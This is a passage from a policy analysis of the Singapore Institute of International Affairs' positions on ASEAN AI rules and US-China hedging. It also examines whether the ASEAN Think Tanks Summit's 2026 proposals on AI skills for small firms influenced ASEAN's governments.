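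A few willing countries could agree on binding rules and let others join later. Speakers at the institute's forums have recommended this approach for other subjects. In 2025 Balakrishnan said that consensus was "sometimes a straitjacket" and that countries should be able to move ahead once enough of them wanted to. A year later Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice-minister of commerce, told the SIIA's forum that cooperation on matters such as digital trade could begin with a few countries. This approach would suit AI rules too, since the members with capable regulators could start without waiting for the rest.

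### What the institute has said about AI rules

The SIIA has published very little about the ASEAN guide and does not seem to have taken a public position on whether AI rules should be binding. The first page of its ASEAN listing runs from June 2022 to May 2026, a period that includes both the guide and its expansion. It has items on storms, clean energy, Timor-Leste and digital economy agreements, but nothing on the guide. The list has no entries between August 2023 and March 2026, so a short commentary may exist elsewhere, though a major report would be harder to miss.

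Tay's remarks at the 2026 Year Opener are the clearest statement on AI by anyone at the institute. He called Singapore a hub and a possible "rule-shaper", and said that AI was advancing at an unprecedented pace, that trust was under pressure and that Singapore was "not a bystander". The press release's extract from these opening remarks contains no view on liability, testing, licensing or the guide. The institute does not lead the AI work for its own think-tank summit. The SIIA's *ATTS Focus Group on AI Skilling Opportunities for SMEs in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes a focus group on AI skills for small companies that the Tech for Good Institute ran on 12 August 2026.

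Readers searching for the institute's views may find *SIIA's Letter on AI Regulation and Access Control Exemptions in Singapore*, which comes from the Software & Information Industry Association, an unrelated American trade body with the same initials. The letter expresses concern that a proposed exemption could weaken intellectual property rights.

The SIIA's views on digital trade are consistent with either a common binding law on AI or a voluntary guide. The institute wants interoperable rules and more certainty for businesses. A binding law would give companies more certainty than a guide that each government can apply or ignore, but it would also cost them more to comply with.

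### Staying open to both powers

The institute has been clearer about the rivalry between the United States and China. Tay said in January 2026 that Singapore's challenge was "not to choose sides but to remain open to all". The institute has taken the same approach at its forums. In 2021, for example, Google and Huawei shared a panel.

This is also the government's position. At the 2025 forum Balakrishnan said that Singapore did not want to be forced to choose sides, and that it should give both powers a stake in its success. *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states* (Chee, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he argued that small and developing countries should help write the rules for technology. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he proposed common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international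 institution to manage AI risks. When Tay calls Singapore a rule-shaper, he is describing the work of ministers and IMDA, and his own institute has no comparable proposal.

Two new organisations make neutrality harder. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, the month before Tay spoke, to secure supply chains for chips, AI technology and rare earth minerals. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and presents it as a champion of emerging economies and accessible AI. Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) write in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* that Singapore and the Philippines are the only ASEAN members to have signed up to Pax Silica. They do not say which members, if any, have joined WAICO.

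Joining Pax Silica did not at first seem to require choosing between the United States and China. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed it, said in January 2026 that he was not interested in a "purity test" for members that also worked with China. Reuters has since seen a draft American letter to Pax Silica partners containing the warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The United States may never send the letter, and the State Department would not comment. If the warning became policy, Singapore might have to abandon its "open to all" position and give up either its place in Pax Silica or any prospect of joining WAICO.

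Chips and cloud services could force a choice even without such a letter. The US government's AI plan, which the Hudson Institute (2026) quotes in a memo sponsored by Google, calls for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards worldwide and turning the country's lead into a lasting alliance. Once a data centre has installed one company's chips and its customers have written software for them, changing supplier is slow and expensive. A planned 360-megawatt site on the Indonesian island of Batam is due to run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators, specialised chips for AI computing, from early 2027. Even if Indonesia calls itself neutral, the site will depend on an American supplier for years.

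Access to models is even less secure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to limit its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to US nationals. The department later lifted the order, but while it was in force, a Southeast Asian bank or hospital that relied on one of these models could have lost access. Wong and colleagues take the episode as a reason for ASEAN to keep its options open. Chinese models are cheaper, and many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A foreign government cannot easily switch off a copy running on a local server, although the operator still has to obtain chips for the server.

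Some of Singapore's neighbours have kept more distance from both powers. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand have stayed out of Pax Silica, and a former Malaysian trade minister said neutrality included buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. This suggests that countries can deal with both sides, particularly if they have something both want. Malaysia, for example, does 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging.

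The institute has not publicly worked through these cases. Its August 2026 forum, held weeks after WAICO's launch, included a panel on "Agency, Rules, and Partnerships", but the SIIA's release mentions neither WAICO nor Pax Silica. Panellists may well have discussed them. Companies deciding where to buy chips or which models to build on would need more specific advice than to stay open to all.

For much of ASEAN, a shortage of skilled people is a more pressing problem than the choice between powers. Wong and colleagues conclude that hedging will last only if countries build their own AI capabilities. They write that Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers but produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year. Cambodia and Laos struggle even more to attract and keep AI specialists, and training people matters far more for them than their position between Washington and Beijing.

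## The route from think tanks to ASEAN, and the evidence of influence

Small companies in Southeast Asia also lack AI skills, and in 2026 a group of think tanks prepared advice for ASEAN's governments on what to do about it. They worked through the ASEAN Think Tanks Summit (ATTS), a yearly meeting in Jakarta that the SIIA organises for the ASEAN-ISIS network. Of all the institute's channels, the summit brings its work on AI closest to ASEAN's leaders, so any influence the institute has on them should be easiest to find here.

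### ASEAN-ISIS and its standing

The ASEAN Institutes of Strategic and International Studies (ASEAN-ISIS) has one think tank from each member state, so the SIIA represents Singapore even though RSIS and ISEAS have far more researchers.

The SIIA does not lead the network now. Kao (2026), in *Closing Address at the 39th Asia-Pacific Roundtable*, names the 2026 chair as Antoinette Raquiza, who heads a foundation in the Philippines. The Philippines also chairs ASEAN in 2026. If the network's chair follows ASEAN's to Singapore in 2027, the SIIA may lead the network that year.

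ASEAN accredits the network and lists it in Annex II of the ASEAN Charter, the association's constitutional treaty, according to SIIA's *3rd ASEAN Think Tanks Summit (ATTS)*. The Charter allows ASEAN to engage with the bodies in that annex. Accreditation makes it easier for the think tanks to meet officials, but it does not give them a vote or a seat in negotiations.

Other groups have a more direct route. The ASEAN Business Advisory Council, a body of company leaders, presents its policy papers and recommendations to ASEAN's leaders in person, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Artificial Intelligence Discussion Paper* (2026). The think tanks' 2026 memorandum, by contrast, was to go to the ASEAN Secretariat and ambassadors.

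ASEAN-ISIS has probably influenced ASEAN before. In June 1991 it proposed that ASEAN's foreign ministers use their yearly meetings with outside powers to discuss security, a subject ASEAN had mostly kept off its official agenda. ASEAN's leaders agreed to this in January 1992. The ASEAN Regional Forum, where Southeast Asian governments discuss security with the United States, China and others, first met in 1994.

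The institutes deserve only part of the credit. Australia and Canada had suggested regional security talks in 1990, and Japan's foreign minister made a similar proposal to ASEAN a few weeks after the institutes did. But the institutes published a specific proposal before the leaders decided, so anyone can compare it with the text of the decision.

### Three summits in Jakarta

The SIIA started the ATTS in September 2024 to revive Track Two dialogue. The German foreign ministry helped pay for the first summit through GIZ, Germany's development agency. ASEAN (2024) put attendance at almost 100, while the Malaysian news agency Bernama reported more than 50 scholars and experts. Diplomats and officials may account for the difference. The first of the five themes was digital connectivity, with the broad aim of a "competitive digital ASEAN", but the list did not mention AI. The organisers planned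 to send ASEAN's leaders a policy memo before the leaders' meeting that October.

At the second summit, on 2 October 2025, the digital theme was trust, particularly the rise in online scams. These scams are a large criminal business in parts of Southeast Asia, where gangs hold trafficked workers in compounds and force them to defraud people. SIIA's *2nd ASEAN Think Tank Summit* (2025) again gives attendance as almost 100. It lists stronger action against scams as a shared priority but does not specify what governments should do.

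The same release lists the funders: Australia's mission to ASEAN, the German foreign ministry, the Swiss embassy in Jakarta, and Singapore's foreign and environment ministries. None is a technology company, so the summit avoided the main conflict of interest in the SIIA's digital reports, but it had a different one because governments were paying for advice to governments. The SIIA may receive no regular funding from Singapore, but two Singapore ministries supported its work on this occasion.

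The third summit, on 14 and 15 September 2026, was larger. More than 150 diplomats, policymakers and researchers attended the opening, according to *ASEAN risks irrelevance as sub-groupings grow, Sec-Gen Kao warns* (Baharudin, 2026). One of its six subjects was "Inclusive AI Adoption among SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). The discussions were private, and Baharudin's report covers the opening speech by ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, who spoke mainly about the risk that smaller security groupings would sideline ASEAN. On AI, he said ASEAN had to spread the benefits widely and not let the technology deepen inequalities.

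Timing limits what these meetings can change. In 2025 the think tanks met 24 days before ASEAN's leaders did, when officials had probably already negotiated most of the texts. In 2026 the gap was two months, which gave the permanent representatives (the members' ambassadors to ASEAN in Jakarta) more time to read a memorandum and consult their governments.

### The proposal on AI skills for small firms

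The Tech for Good Institute, the think tank that Grab founded, leads the summit's work on digital transformation. It held an online focus group on AI skills on 12 August 2026. The institute's *Building the AI Capabilities Southeast Asia’s SMEs Need to Stay Competitive* (2026) says the participants represented Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Laos and Timor-Leste. The list omits Malaysia and Indonesia, the region's largest economy. The caption to the group picture names 15 people, seven of them from the institute or the SIIA. The others include academics, consultants and Laurence Liew of AI Singapore, the national AI programme.

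The institute says that micro, small and medium-sized firms provide 85% of employment in ASEAN and 45% of its GDP, and that AI could contribute up to 18% to the region's GDP if the transition is inclusive. It does not explain the 18% figure. Estimates of this kind usually assume that companies will adopt AI widely, which is what the focus group was worried about.

Participants agreed on three priorities. One was for governments to help firms rebuild whole business processes. Most small firms use AI to save time on single tasks, such as design or marketing, and the group thought this brought no lasting advantage. A real financial return would come from changes such as cutting a four-day process to 30 minutes. The group also heard that AI projects run with outside partners are about twice as likely to lead to adoption. Firms that can afford a partner may have been more likely to succeed anyway,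 which weakens this as evidence for bringing in partners.

Their next priority was to assess a firm's readiness before offering it training, since a restaurant and a manufacturer need different courses. Vietnam plans to provide assessments, advice and training to at least 500,000 smaller firms by 2030. But no widely used index measures how ready small firms are for AI. Without one, governments will find it hard to decide where to send help and to judge later whether it worked.

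The group also wanted a company's obligations to depend on how risky its use of AI is, not on its size. This makes sense because a small lender that uses AI to reject loan applications can harm a customer as much as a large bank can. The proposal is also close to existing policy, since the ASEAN AI guide already ties the level of human control to the risk of harm.

Participants' most useful proposals were simpler documentation templates for the guide and a sandbox that smaller businesses could use more easily. A company with five employees has nobody to write a long risk assessment, and a template could save it from hiring a consultant. Grab has an interest in the subject because many small restaurants and shops sell through its app, but none of the three priorities favours its products.

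The SIIA (2026) said in advance that participants at the September summit would discuss the focus group's recommendations and that the results would contribute to a policy memorandum. The Secretariat and the permanent representatives would receive the memorandum before the leaders' summit in November.

That memorandum also covered subjects other than AI. SIIA's *ATTS Focus Group on Strengthening ASEAN’s Energy Security and Regional Economic Resilience* (2026) describes a similar online meeting on 28 August, which the institute held with the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia. The energy group had a draft policy paper to consider, but neither account of the AI group mentions one.

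The SIIA does not appear to have published the 2026 memorandum, so outsiders cannot check how much of the focus group's advice remained after the September discussion or what the ambassadors received.

### What governments had already decided

ASEAN's governments had taken up AI for small firms well before the focus group met. At the national launch of the Philippine chairmanship, Marcos promised to promote AI adoption and support smaller businesses (*Speech by President Ferdinand R. Marcos Jr. at the National Launch*). In May 2026 ASEAN's leaders welcomed a Philippine proposal for an "AI MSME Hub", which would give micro, small and medium-sized firms tools, training, advice and shared computing resources, according to GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026).

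Officials were also preparing a leaders' declaration on AI and the growth of small firms, as THEPHILBIZNEWS's *AI, MSMEs, and digital trade anchor ASEAN’s new growth strategy* (2026) reported that month. The Philippine government planned its own ASEAN AI Summit for September, to collect companies' views and encourage partnerships. The think tanks were also due to discuss AI in September.

On 17 June Teo said that helping more businesses adopt AI would be a major priority for Singapore's 2027 chairmanship. She said Singapore would build on the Philippines' work with small firms, as Baharudin reported in *The Straits Times* that day. The focus group met eight weeks later, so it cannot have put the subject on either country's agenda and could at most have influenced how they approached it.

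Teo's other priorities for 2027 are to improve the mechanisms for moving data across borders and to align the members' approaches to AI governance. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong accepted the chairmanship on 17 November 2026 and called for further steps towards a single ASEAN market, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). The SIIA has made similar recommendations since 2022, asking for freer data flows and interoperable rules. If ASEAN moves in that direction next year, Singapore's chairmanship will be a simpler explanation than the institute's advice.

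The November summit produced so much that a few matches with the think tanks' advice would be weak evidence of influence. Marcos claimed more than 100 outcomes for the Philippine chairmanship, according to *Marcos hails Philippines’ ASEAN chairship, highlights over 100 outcomes* (Sarabia, 2026). The think tanks had discussed six broad subjects, including energy, AI and transnational security, so their advice would probably overlap with some of the outcomes even if no official had read it.

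The think tanks discussed online scams in 2025, for example, and a year later ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration against fraudulent recruitment. Silvestre (2026) reports in *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits* that it covers online job offers that lure workers into scam operations. But the leaders had already adopted a declaration on technology and human trafficking in May 2023, before the first ATTS.

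Evidence of the focus group's influence would have to come from details that governments had not already proposed. GMA News and THEPHILBIZNEWS mention neither documentation templates nor a sandbox in their reports of the leaders' May statement. But Teo promised "governance toolkits" in June, which could easily include templates. The easier sandbox for small firms would therefore be the strongest evidence of influence if it appeared in ASEAN's AI documents during 2027.

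### How much influence the SIIA can show

The SIIA clearly has access to ASEAN. Kao has spoken at all three summits. The SIIA says that on a trip to Jakarta to prepare for one of them, Tay met the permanent representatives of the Philippines and Singapore, Indonesia's vice-minister of foreign affairs, and the ambassadors to ASEAN of Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Japan. These are the people an institute would need to persuade, although only two of the ambassadors represented ASEAN members. The SIIA (2026) also reports that Tay spoke about the ATTS on a panel at the ASEAN Secretariat in May.

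There is less evidence that the think tanks set the agenda. In its release, the SIIA aligned the 2025 summit with the theme of Malaysia's chairmanship, and in its notice for 2026 it said the meeting would take inspiration from the Philippines' theme. This makes sense if the aim is to give officials advice they can use that year, but it means governments choose the broad subjects first.

Officials have praised the summit without crediting it with particular decisions. *ASEAN Chief Urges Think Tanks To Bolster Bloc’s Resilience* (Anuar, 2025) reports that Kao wanted policy institutes to play a bigger part in shaping ASEAN's future. ASEAN (2025) adds that he asked them for practical recommendations. Neither account mentions ASEAN having adopted an earlier recommendation. Teo credited the Philippines when she explained Singapore's plans for small firms.

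A sceptic could conclude that the think tanks mostly repeat what governments have already decided. The order of events in 2026 and the public money behind the 2025 summit both fit this view. Seeking agreement may also weaken the think tanks' advice. At the May panel, Tay said ASEAN should find language and approaches that all its members could accept. Think tanks that follow this principle have little reason to propose measures that some governments would reject, such as binding AI rules or liability for companies whose systems cause harm, even if the region needs them.

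Defenders of Track Two can reply that quiet advice leaves few traces because officials prefer it that way. An official who hears a good idea at a closed meeting may present it as the ministry's own, since other governments might accept it more readily from a colleague than from a foreign think tank. The meetings may also be most useful to the countries with the fewest specialists. A researcher from Laos or Timor-Leste who has discussed the ASEAN AI guide with colleagues from Singapore can explain it to officials at home, and nobody would record that as a result of the summit.

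This reply is plausible, and it would be unfair to expect much from a summit that has met only three times. The ASEAN Regional Forum first met three years after the institutes made their proposal. But the reply only explains why evidence of influence might be missing. Evidence would also be missing if officials had thanked the think tanks for the memorandum and done nothing with it.

The SIIA could make the question of influence easier to settle by publishing each memorandum after the leaders have met, when it can no longer disrupt the negotiations. It could do so without revealing who said what in private. Readers could then see whether the proposal for a small-firm sandbox reached the permanent representatives, and compare its wording with what ASEAN's working group on AI produces under Singapore's chairmanship.
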